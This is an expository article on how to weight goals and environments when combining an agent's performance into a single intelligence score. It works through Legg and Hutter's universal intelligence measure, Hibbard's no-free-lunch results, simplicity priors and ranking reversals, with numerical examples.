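# How to weight goals when combining an agent's performance into one intelligence score

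## What a weight does in a single intelligence score

An intelligence score for an artificial agent is a single number for how well the agent does at many different things. Researchers want such scores for roughly the same reason psychologists wanted the IQ, to compare individuals whose abilities differ. With machines, the differences can be extreme. A chess program, a household robot and a person have little in common except that each can succeed or fail at something.

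Most agents succeed at some goals and fail at others, so combining their results into one score requires a weight for each goal, a number that sets how much it counts. Researchers have proposed weighting all goals equally, giving simple problems more weight, matching the mix of problems in the real world, following the evaluator's purposes, and starting from what the agent itself is trying to do. Two of these rules can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders, even when applied to the same measurements.

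### Agents, environments, goals and performance

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. An environment is whatever the agent acts on and receives observations from, and a goal is a standard for scoring the agent's behaviour there. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), on which much of the later formal work builds, illustrates these terms with a guessing game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will come up heads before they settle. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the coins and the person paying out are the environment, and the payout rule defines the goal.

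Performance, written V, is the agent's expected score on one goal in one environment. It is an expected score because a bad player can get lucky. With fair coins, a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and a player who always guesses "two" earns 25. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, always guessing "two" earns 64 cents and always guessing "one" earns 32. Which of these players is better at the game overall depends on how much weight each version gets. A cleverer player would keep a tally, switch guesses once the coins looked biased, and come close to the higher figure in both versions.

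Measuring performance on a single goal already requires weighting early rewards against later ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning only 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle after that. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the second leads by about 936 to 900 after 1,000. To handle this, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment has its own balance between early and late reward. This moves the choice of balance into the description of the environment but doesn't remove it.

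### The weighted sum

Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, give the general definition of a weighted intelligence measure. Take a non-negative weight for each environment, multiply the agent's performance in that environment by the weight, and add up the results. Written for goals, with w(g) for the weight on goal g, the score of an agent A is

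score(A) = Σ w(g) × V(A, g)

where the sum runs over all the goals. The function w is the goal importance function. The definition places hardly any restriction on it: weights may not be negative, and that is all. Legg and Hutter's own measure is the special case in which an environment's weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. *AI Evaluation* (2014) treats that measure as one more way of aggregating performance over a set of environments, a scheme that other researchers had already formulated several times, and locates the crucial decision in the choice of distribution over the set.

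In their definition of intelligence, Alexander and colleagues follow Legg and Hutter in making the goal part of the environment, which gives the agent a numerical reward with each observation. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are therefore two environments, each with its own weight. This keeps the definition simple, but the blog post *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* objects that an agent that is superb at making paperclips should not be called stupid for making few staples.

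*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to separate probability distributions over goals and over environments. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates this definition, measuring performance over the time-scales natural to each goal, and adds a version that adjusts for the computing effort the agent uses. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines a task as an environment paired with a utility function (a rule that assigns a value to outcomes) and generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. For questions of autonomy, it starts from a distribution over goals and converts each goal into a task.

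Drawing the goal and the environment independently from separate distributions saves work but can be too rigid, because the weight on each pair is then the product of two numbers. Suppose the goals are keeping warm and keeping cool, and the environments are the Arctic and the Sahara. Anyone who weights warmth ten times as heavily as coolness in the Arctic must then do the same in the Sahara. Weighting each pair directly removes this problem and still makes the score a weighted sum, but ten goals and ten environments then need 100 weights instead of 20.

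### Three agents and three goals

Suppose that three agents have the following performances, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the three goals, A scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71. The same calculation for the other agents, and for two other sets of weights, gives this:

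| Weights on goals 1, 2, 3 | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.31 | A |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.53 | B |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.76 | C |

Each agent ranks first in exactly one row, even though the agents themselves don't change between rows. A ranking reversal is a change of weights that puts one agent above another that previously scored higher.

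To see exactly when A beats B, subtract B's score from A's. The difference is w₁(0.9 − 0.6) + w₂(0.5 − 0.6) + w₃(0.2 − 0.6), so A beats B when

0.3w₁ − 0.1w₂ − 0.4w₃ > 0.

Each coefficient is A's lead over B on one goal, and it is negative where A trails B. With the weights in the top row of the table, the expression comes to 0.18 − 0.03 − 0.04 = 0.11, the gap between 0.71 and 0.60. With equal weights, it is about −0.07.

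The leader can change without extreme weights. If the weight on goal 2 stays at 0.3 and the remaining 0.7 shifts from goal 3 to goal 1, C leads until the weight on goal 1 reaches about 0.28, B leads from there to about 0.44, and A leads after that. Two evaluators who put 0.25 and 0.45 on goal 1 would name different winners, though they would probably consider their disagreement minor.

The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of any two agents, provided each is better than the other at some goal. An agent that leads on a goal will score higher overall if that goal gets enough weight, and how much is enough depends on the size of both agents' leads. B's lead over A on goal 2 is only 0.1, but with weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, B clearly wins overall, 0.600 to 0.505.

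Designers of human intelligence tests also have to choose how to weight different abilities. According to Legg and Hutter, the psychologist David Wechsler thought the early tests relied too much on verbal skill, which put deaf people and people tested in a second language at a disadvantage. He added non-verbal problems so that verbal skill made up less of the total. He also thought testers should report results by area alongside the overall IQ, so that readers could see what went into it. Different cultures emphasise different abilities, and Legg and Hutter doubt that a truly objective comparison of scores is possible. They write that "the problem of how to weight performance in different areas is fundamental" and that they will have to deal with it in their own definition of machine intelligence too.

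### What no choice of weights can change

A fourth agent, D, has performances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. One agent dominates another when it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. A dominates D because it does better on goals 1 and 3 and equally well on goal 2. A's lead over D is 0.4w₁ + 0.1w₃, which has no negative term, so no permitted weights can put D ahead. If every weight is positive, A is ahead. If an evaluator puts all the weight on goal 2, the two tie at 0.5.

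B dominates D as well, so D can never come first in this group, but it need not come last. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, D scores 0.46 and C only 0.31, because C is so poor at goal 1. With the weights reversed, D scores 0.26 and C scores 0.76. The order of C and D therefore depends on the weights, as does the order of A and B. Some researchers use dominance to rank agents without fixing one set of weights, but this leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

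No choice of weights can make a mixture of agents outscore its best member, either. Alexander and colleagues prove that one can mix agents in fixed proportions, and that the mixture's score is the average of its members' scores, weighted by those proportions. The mixture behaves like an agent that picks one member at random at the start and acts as that member for the whole interaction. An even mixture of A and C therefore performs at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and its score lies halfway between A's and C's under any weights. It ties with them if their scores are equal and otherwise falls below the better one.

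Suppose an agent E has performances of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.55. Neither A nor C dominates it, since E beats A on goal 3 and C on goal 1. But the mixture of A and C beats E on every goal, and under any weights at least one of A and C scores as high as the mixture. So no weights make E the winner among A, C and E, even though E has no very low performance. A weighted sum does not reward evenness. B came first under equal weights because its performances add up to 1.8 and the others' to 1.6, and an equally even agent with a total of 1.5 would have lost to both specialists. An evaluator who minds bad failures more than a low average needs something besides the sum, and *The Relativity of AGI* defines a tail-robust variant of its score alongside the average.

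### Rescaling a goal is reweighting it

So far every goal has been scored from 0 to 1. Suppose goal 3 is scored out of 10 instead, so that A, B and C get 2, 6 and 10 on it. Their plain averages over the three goals are then 1.13, 2.40 and 3.53, and C wins, whereas B won with equal weights on the old scale. Multiplying all the scores on a goal by ten has the same effect as multiplying the goal's weight by ten, because w × (10V) = (10w) × V. The plain average on the new scale therefore ranks the agents the same way as weights of 1/12, 1/12 and 10/12 on the old one.

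Stretching one goal's results relative to another's can change how agents rank. Adding a constant to every agent's result on a goal doesn't, because it raises every total by the same amount. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor doesn't change the ranking either, so only the ratios between weights matter, and an evaluator with three goals really chooses two numbers.

This is why formal measures put bounds on performance. Legg and Hutter keep it between 0 and 1, and Alexander and colleagues between −1 and 1. The bounds help, but they do not fix the scale. An environment that gives a perfect player 0.1 and a hopeless one 0 is within these bounds, but it has a tenth of the influence of an environment that gives them 1 and 0 at the same nominal weight. Legg and Hutter also describe a complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. Every agent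 gets the same reward there, so the environment could carry a huge weight without affecting any comparison. A reader therefore learns little from a goal's weight without also knowing how far apart the agents' scores on that goal can be.

### Four things a weight can mean

A household robot might have two goals, folding the laundry and dealing with a kitchen fire. If the weights reflect how likely the robot is to face each task, laundry gets nearly all the weight. If they reflect how much the owner cares about each task, the fire gets much more. If they reflect difficulty, laundry may gain again, since smothering a burning pan with a lid may be easier than folding a fitted sheet. The weights can also depend on how often the test samples each task. A laboratory that runs 200 laundry trials and stages two fires, then averages over all the trials, gives laundry a hundred times the weight of fire,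 perhaps without anybody intending it.

Legg and Hutter interpret weights as likelihoods. In their measure, the agent does not know which environment it is in. Many hypotheses about the environment fit what it has seen so far, so it needs a prior probability for each, and Legg and Hutter use those probabilities as the weights. The score is then the agent's expected performance in the ordinary statistical sense. Such weights have to be justified by what agents should expect to encounter, and Legg and Hutter justify theirs by arguing that a rational agent prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

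That argument does not show that anybody should care more about simple environments. An owner could accept all of it and still mind a fire more than a creased shirt. Ordinary decision-making takes both likelihood and concern into account by multiplying them. If one task in a thousand is a fire and the rest are laundry, and the owner minds failure in a fire 5,000 times as much, the products are 5 for the fire and just under 1 for the laundry. But estimating likelihood requires evidence about kitchens, while estimating concern requires evidence about the owner.

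Weighting goals by difficulty can have the opposite effect from weighting them by likelihood. An examiner who gives more marks for harder questions wants weights that rise with difficulty, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights fall as environments become more complex. They say explicitly that they weight environments by complexity, not difficulty, and warn that the two are different. For example, an environment with constant maximal reward is very complex, but every strategy is optimal in it. Anyone who objects that their measure gives too little credit for hard problems is asking for a different kind of weight, and needs to argue why difficulty deserves credit.

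Sampling is the reading that people are most likely to adopt by accident. Legg and Hutter point out that a practical test can only use a finite sample of environments, and that the result of a standard intelligence test depends on which types of problem it contains and how the testers weight each score. If agents A, B and C take a ten-item test with six items for goal 1, three for goal 2 and one for goal 3, the plain average over the items gives the goals weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so A wins. A tester who knows the counts can avoid these accidental weights by averaging the items within each goal first and then applying the weights they want. The tester still has to decide which weights to use, and a larger sample does not help with that. Six hundred items for goal 1 would give a more precise estimate of performance on that goal, but no reason to count it six times as much as goal 3.

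These readings are easy to confuse because the mathematics is the same for all of them. Alexander and colleagues prove that the weighted score equals the agent's performance in a single environment, provided that the weights add up to 1 and the agent's expected running total stays between −1 and 1 in every environment with a positive weight. That single environment works like a lottery that picks one of the original environments, with a probability equal to its weight, without revealing its choice to the agent. The theorem holds wherever the weights came from. If the robot's owner sets a weight of 5/6 on fires purely out of worry, the score is the same as the one that suits a robot whose kitchen is on fire five times out of six.

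## Why equal weights do not settle the matter

An evaluator who counts laundry more than cooking has to explain why, so weighting them equally looks like a way to avoid the choice. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, describe the same reasoning in optimisation research, where people justify a uniform average over all problems by assuming that they have no prior knowledge of the problem they will face. Equal weights also have a practical advantage, because once everyone has agreed on a list of goals, nobody can adjust the weights to favour a particular agent.

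Arguing for equal weights from ignorance makes sense only if the weights represent how likely each goal is to come up. An agent's owner may not know which chores will come up, but she can still know which ones she cares about. Even as likelihoods, equal weights are hard to defend, and they are impossible for an infinite list of goals because they can't add up to one.

### Infinitely many environments

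Legg and Hutter's measure covers all computable environments, and there are infinitely many of them. If each one gets a weight of one in a million, the weights of the first two million add up to 2, and the total keeps growing without limit. An agent that performs at 0.5 in every environment and an agent that performs at 0.6 in every environment then both score infinity. The same happens with any other equal positive weight, however small. If every weight is zero, both agents score zero.

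Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that weights with a finite total must approach zero along an infinite list of environments. If the total is 1, at most 100 environments can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and at most 1,000 can have a weight of 0.001 or more. He adds that a finite number of environments always determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten environments carry 99.9% of the total. The evaluator can choose which environments carry most of the weight, but can't avoid concentrating it on a finite number of them.

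An evaluator might try to get around this by taking an equally weighted average over the first n environments and seeing where it settles as n grows, but the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose agent P scores 1 in every even-numbered environment and 0 in every odd-numbered one, while agent Q scores 0.4 everywhere. P's average settles at 0.5, above Q's. If the evaluator reorders the list so that two odd-numbered environments come before each even-numbered one, every environment still appears exactly once, but P's average settles at 1/3, below Q's.

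### A finite list of every environment

A finite list removes this problem, and Hibbard thinks physics gives a good reason to use one. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information, which would make it a finite state machine with up to 2 to the power of 10⁹⁰ states.

A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and each action the agent might take there, a table specifies the next state, the observation and the reward. Hibbard takes all the machines within some range of sizes, assigns a total weight to each size, and divides that weight equally among the machines of that size. He can give larger sizes more total weight than smaller ones, but on an infinite list of sizes the weights could not keep increasing indefinitely.

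Hibbard then proves that every agent gets the same score under two conditions. The list must contain exactly the machines that never enter the same state twice, and the scored period must be no longer than the number of states. This score is the plain average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0, 0.2 and 1, every agent scores 0.4, including one that learns quickly, one that acts at random and one that tries to fail. He published the result in a journal as *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011). The title refers to the "no free lunch" theorem, in which Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

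The proof matches environments that differ in a single reward. For any machine that gives a reward of 0 when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state, the list also contains a machine with an identical table except that it gives 1 there. Neither machine ever returns to an old state, so the agent can't have tried that action in that state before. It therefore can't tell the two machines apart before it reaches that point, and it is equally likely to get there in both. Each environment that gives the agent 1 at a given step thus has an equally weighted partner that gives 0. With more than two possible rewards, the same matching makes each reward equally common. The average reward at every step is then the average of the possible rewards, whatever the agent has done before.

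The ban on returning to a state is essential. Consider the four possible machines with a single state and two actions, where each action has a fixed reward of 0 or 1. Over two steps, an agent that repeats an action after a reward of 1 and switches after a reward of 0 collects 1.25 on average. An agent that does the reverse collects 0.75. The two agents score differently under equal weights because each gets a second try at the same choice.

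Hibbard admits that his condition may seem artificial, but argues that the physical universe meets it because, by the second law of thermodynamics, the universe as a whole never returns to an earlier state. That is fair, but states that never repeat exactly can still resemble each other. A kitchen is never in exactly the same state twice, yet a hot pan today is a lot like a hot pan yesterday, and a cook can learn from the resemblance. Hibbard himself says that people learn to predict the world in this way. Resemblance is useless on his list because the list includes every possible way of attaching rewards to the new state and weights them all equally.

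### Predicting two bits

A much smaller case shows the same effect. An agent predicts a sequence of two bits and sees the first bit before it guesses the second. Two predictors both start by guessing 0. For the second bit, one repeats the first bit and the other guesses its opposite. The table gives the number of correct guesses.

| Sequence | Guess 0, then repeat | Guess 0, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
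| 00 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Average with equal weights | 1 | 1 |
| Average with weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, every other predictor also gets one bit right on average. Half the sequences start with 0, so any first guess is right half the time. After either first bit, 0 and 1 are equally common, so any second guess is right half the time too.

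The last row gives 00 and 11 a weight of 0.4 each and the other two sequences 0.1 each. The first bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the second now matches it 80% of the time, so the repeating predictor leads by 1.3 to 0.7. If 01 and 10 get the large weights instead, the two scores swap.

Longer sequences don't help. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, a blog post, argues this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours simple explanations. On some sequences the method does worse than chance forever, and averaged over every possible sequence it is wrong as often as it is right.

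### What equal weights assume

The tie undermines the argument from ignorance. An evaluator who gives all sequences equal weight because she knows nothing is in effect assuming that each bit is a fair coin toss, independent of the bits before it. After seeing a thousand zeros in a row, she would still give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all functions are close to random, so a uniform distribution puts most of its weight on near-random ones. Among binary sequences of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself, so her equal weights make her nearly certain that there is nothing to learn.

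She could accept this and conclude that, for all she knows, no agent is better than any other. That position is consistent, but she would be giving up on comparing agents, which was the purpose of the score. She would also have to deny that keeping a tally helps when guessing flips of coins that may be biased.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the full set of possible problems as a test of intelligence. It argues that intelligence can only be applied in worlds with some regularities, so failing on the full set does not count against it. Hibbard similarly argues that a useful score has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. I think that's right, but it leaves open which regularities should count, and the two predictors above imply different answers.

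### How far unequal weights help

Edmonds argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments uniformly, but they thought it conceivable that a more general theorem of this kind might limit computable agents.

Everitt and colleagues study how much unequal weights help in optimisation, where the task is to find the highest value of an unknown function by testing one point at a time. With uniform weights, a search that climbs towards higher values finds the highest value no sooner, on average, than one that heads downhill. Everitt and colleagues cite Igel and Toussaint's result that all optimisers tie on every measure of performance if and only if functions that are rearrangements of each other have equal weights.

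Many unequal weightings meet this condition. Take functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points. An evaluator could give a weight of 0.3 to each of the three functions with a single 1, and 1/30 to each of the three with two 1s. These weights are far from equal, but every optimiser still ties because the weights give no information about where a 1 is likely to be.

Everitt and colleagues then halve a function's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. They prove that this breaks the tie once the set of points is large enough. But the expected number of tests needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever the search strategy. This is because of functions that are 0 everywhere except at one point. With a million points, about 20 bits are enough to specify the location of the exception, so these functions are simple and get substantial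 weight. Yet a test that returns 0 doesn't indicate where to look next, and if every location is equally likely, any strategy needs about 500,000 tests on average.

Despite these proofs, one strategy can still be far better than another in practice. The proofs only guarantee that the number of tests is at least some fixed fraction of the number of points, and that fraction may be tiny. For an optimiser with a 100-bit description, it is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the same kind of weighting works much better for predicting sequences, where an agent doesn't have to choose between exploring and using what it has learned.

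### Splitting a goal in two

The winner under equal weights also depends on how the evaluator counts goals. In the earlier example with agents A, B and C, B won under equal weights with 0.60, and the other two scored 0.53. Suppose the evaluator splits goal 3 into two identical goals. Each of the four goals now has a weight of 0.25, so the original goal 3 has a total weight of 0.5, and C wins with 0.65. If the evaluator splits goal 1 instead, again with equal weights on all four goals, A wins with 0.625.

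Merging exact duplicates solves this case, but real goals are rarely exact duplicates. Folding shirts and folding towels could count as one goal or two, and folding fitted sheets could be a third. An evaluator might merge them because they use the same skill, but that requires a theory of skills. If evaluators instead separate them because they are different chores, they need a reason not to count folding blue shirts as another goal.

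Everitt and colleagues note that the uniform distribution lacks this property, which is called regrouping invariance. They also give an example of how much can depend on what one counts. A uniform distribution over functions favours randomness, but they consider it arguably more natural to start from a uniform distribution over the programs that generate functions. They formalise this by feeding a computer random coin flips as its program. Short programs then come up much more often than long ones, so equally likely coin flips give functions very unequal weights.

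Hibbard's result also depends on how machines are counted. A machine may have a state that it never enters, and the entries for that state in its table can be anything without affecting its behaviour. Each version counts as a separate machine. Hibbard acknowledges that his model implicitly weights behaviours by the number of machines that produce them. He wanted to construct a version of Legg and Hutter's measure in which all agents nearly tie, but he could not carry the proof over because their measure counts each behaviour once, however many machines produce it.

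### Short lists chosen on purpose

Equal weights can still be reasonable for a short, carefully chosen list of goals. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, simulates groups of artificial agents that divide several problems among themselves, and weights the problems equally in one of his set-ups. Equal weights are a sensible baseline there because the experimenter chooses the problems and readers can see what they are. Using them does not require the claim that they represent ignorance about all possible problems.

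A short list can leave out most of the patternless environments that produce Hibbard's tie. But leaving out an environment gives it a weight of zero, which is a much stronger judgement than giving it a slightly smaller weight. In the two-bit case, a list containing only 00 and 11, weighted equally, gives the repeating predictor 1.5 and the alternating one 0.5. A list containing only 01 and 10 reverses those scores, so an evaluator who picks either list decides which predictor wins before assigning any weights.

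An evaluator who uses equal weights therefore still has to justify the choice of goals on the list. For a household robot, the evaluator might list ten chores that each come up about once a week and matter about equally to the owner. Equal weights are reasonable there because the evaluator has used frequency and importance to choose the entries. If a colleague then proposes to replace "laundry" with "washing", "drying" and "folding", laundry's share of the total weight would rise from 10% to 25%. The evaluator can object to that increase only by appealing to a view about how much laundry ought to count.

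## Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter propose giving simpler environments more weight. They measure simplicity by the length of a computer program, so no examiner has to judge it. They call the resulting score universal intelligence and argue explicitly for its weights, so readers can check each step of the argument.

### How the measure works

In each cycle of interaction, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, such as "cold" with a reward of 0 or "warm" with a reward of 1, and the agent responds with an action from a finite list. Formally, an agent is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment is the same kind of rule for observations and rewards. Neither definition depends on inner workings, so a program and a person pressing buttons both count as agents.

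Performance, V, is the agent's expected total reward, which can never exceed 1. Legg and Hutter considered the usual alternative of shrinking each later reward by a fixed factor. But with a factor of 0.95, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and for any factor, some task requires planning further ahead. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Some critics find it unrealistic for the universe to cap anyone's reward. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state and caps the reward, but for simplicity they make this system part of the environment.

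The sum covers every such environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. These environments can involve chance. A short program can compute the 50% chance of heads on each toss of a fair coin, even though no program can predict the results. Legg and Hutter answer the objection that the real world may not be computable by arguing that standard physics, including quantum theory, contains no law that is uncomputable in this sense. If physicists did find one, a computable approximation would still be very accurate in a huge range of situations.

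An environment's simplicity can be measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A string of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, because a program has to list the tosses. Program length depends on the programming language, so K is relative to a reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any K, the length of a program that translates between the two.

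An environment's weight is 2^−K, so each extra bit halves it. The halving reflects the two possible values of a bit. Random coin flips produce a given 3-bit program one time in 8 and a given 10-bit program one time in 1,024. To keep the total finite, no complete program may be the beginning of another. Otherwise there could be two programs of 1 bit, four of 2 bits, eight of 3 bits and so on, and each length would add another 1 to the total. With this rule, the total can't exceed 1. These weights are the universal prior, and universal intelligence, written Υ, is the weighted sum that uses them:

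Υ(A) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(A, μ)

Here A is the agent, and μ ranges over all the environments in the class. No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate this score exactly, and practical tests need a substitute.

### How fast the weights fall

A single environment of 3 bits counts as much as 128 environments of 10 bits, and the ratios soon become astronomical.

| Complexity K | Weight of one environment | Number that match one 3-bit environment |
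|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 128 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 131,072 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | about 1.6 × 10²⁹ |

Weights differ just as sharply among complex environments. Suppose describing a household robot's kitchen takes 10,000 bits, and specifying a pattern on the tiles takes 20 more. The kitchen with patterned tiles then gets about a millionth of the weight of the plain one, although the pattern makes no difference to the robot's job.

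### The argument from Occam's razor

The case for these weights starts from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a typical intelligence test question, in which the test taker must give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, then 58 for k = 5. The correct answer on the test is 10 because using Occam's razor is considered intelligent.

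Their argument for the weights has three premises:

1. Among hypotheses that fit the observations, an intelligent agent prefers the simpler ones.
2. A measure of intelligence should reward that preference, at least on average.
3. To reward it on average, the measure has to give simpler environments more weight.

The words "on average" matter because the razor can fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". By the 13th note, any sensible player says "yes" every time. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the 13th note. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, so they don't want a measure that depends on a single case.

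Giving simpler environments more weight makes the average favor agents that do well in them. For example, one environment might reward answering 10 and another might reward answering 58. With equal weights, an agent that answers 10 ties with an agent that answers 58. If each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, and the environment that rewards 58 takes 20 more bits to describe, the agent that answers 10 gets about a million times as much credit.

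These premises imply that simpler environments should weigh more, but not how much more. Suppose agent X scores 0.5 in one 3-bit environment and 0 everywhere else, while agent Y scores 0.9 in each of 100 10-bit environments and 0 everywhere else. If each extra bit halves the weight, Y leads 0.088 to 0.063. If each extra bit divides the weight by four, X leads 0.0078 to 0.00009. Both schemes give simpler environments more weight, so an evaluator needs another reason to choose between them.

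Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, maintain that the universal prior follows from first principles and is not an arbitrary choice. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes its most notable property as dominance over every rival in a broad class that includes all the computable ones. For each rival, the universal prior gives every hypothesis at least some fixed fraction of the weight that the rival gives it. An agent that starts from the universal prior therefore never rules out a hypothesis to which a rival gives weight, and with enough data it can catch up with an agent that started from the rival. Weights that fall by a factor of four per bit lack this property. Dominance is a good reason for an agent to reason with the universal prior, but an evaluator scoring agents is in a different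 position.

### Complexity and difficulty

An environment can have a high complexity K and still be easy, even though people often describe intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Legg and Hutter consider a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, so their example of a complex environment that always gives the maximal reward is easy. They weight environments by K because Occam's razor is about hypotheses, and a hypothesis describes the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect the reward.

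The two quantities are still related. Hernández-Orallo (2014) points out in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that an environment's complexity is roughly an upper limit on the complexity of an acceptable solution, so a simple environment can't be very difficult in this sense. This is true even of chess, which has short rules but is hard to play well. A short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end, given an absurd amount of time. A definition that counts chess as difficult therefore has to include running time as well as program length. Hernández-Orallo uses a formula that adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program.

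He objects that examiners would normally weight hard problems more than easy ones, or at least equally. He prefers to decide first how much each level of difficulty counts, then how to choose tasks within a level. If all levels count equally, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 20 scores twice as much as one that stops at 10. Since Legg and Hutter intend their weights as likelihoods, they can reply that extra marks for hard problems would distort the score. That reply depends on their claim that simple environments are more likely.

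### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check their measure against intuition by ranking several agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit any regularity. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because it excels in one environment with a tiny weight and fails elsewhere. Legg and Hutter place both below a basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, then takes that action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

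The basic learner fails at a game that rewards an agent for switching between "up" and "down", because it doesn't take its own previous action into account. An agent that keeps statistics on the last two cycles can learn to alternate, so it ranks higher. But this agent still fails on a playground slide, where resting gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a large one. Over two cycles, climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting twice. An agent that adds up the next two rewards before it acts will climb, so it ranks higher still.

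Legg and Hutter argue for this order informally, and an agent can still do worse than a lower-ranked one in some environments. In the switching game, the basic learner does worse than the random agent. After its first successful switch, it learns to expect reward from the new action, so it mostly repeats that action, and repeating earns nothing. If it starts with estimates of zero and breaks ties at random, it collects about 36% of the available reward on average, while the random agent collects 50%. The switching game is very simple, so its weight is substantial, and the basic learner's higher total has to come from other environments. Legg and Hutter think it beats the random agent in almost all of them, but that depends on environments having regularities. In Hibbard's list of machines that never repeat a state, the two agents tie.

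*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the maximum score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Genewein and colleagues stress that this makes it the best on the weighted average, not in every environment. AIXI, which no computer can run, starts with the universal prior over environments and updates it as observations come in. It then considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

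The fact that AIXI scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure does little to support the weights, because they derived the measure from an ordering that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. Hutter also proved that AIXI's performance approaches the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this, which is more independent evidence in AIXI's favour.

Legg and Hutter are unsure whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. If an algorithm from 2007 did outscore a person, many readers would take that as evidence against the measure. Such a result is possible because the measure gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe, and the environments people handle best, such as kitchens and conversations, take very long programs.

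### Whether simple environments dominate the score

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. For comparison, the word "refrigerator" takes 96 bits in ordinary computer text. Halmes also criticises the very high weight on the simplest problems.

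Hernández-Orallo's analysis qualifies this objection. The total weight at each level of complexity is the weight of one environment multiplied by the number of environments at that level, and that number can grow almost as fast as the weight shrinks. How fast it grows depends on how programs mark where they end. Suppose programs consist of 4-bit characters, with one character reserved for the end, and every program describes a different environment. Programs of up to 100 bits then carry 80% of the total weight. With 12-bit characters, they carry 0.2%. Hernández-Orallo also cites a proof that the average complexity of environments under the universal prior is infinite, although most of the weight could still be on simple ones.

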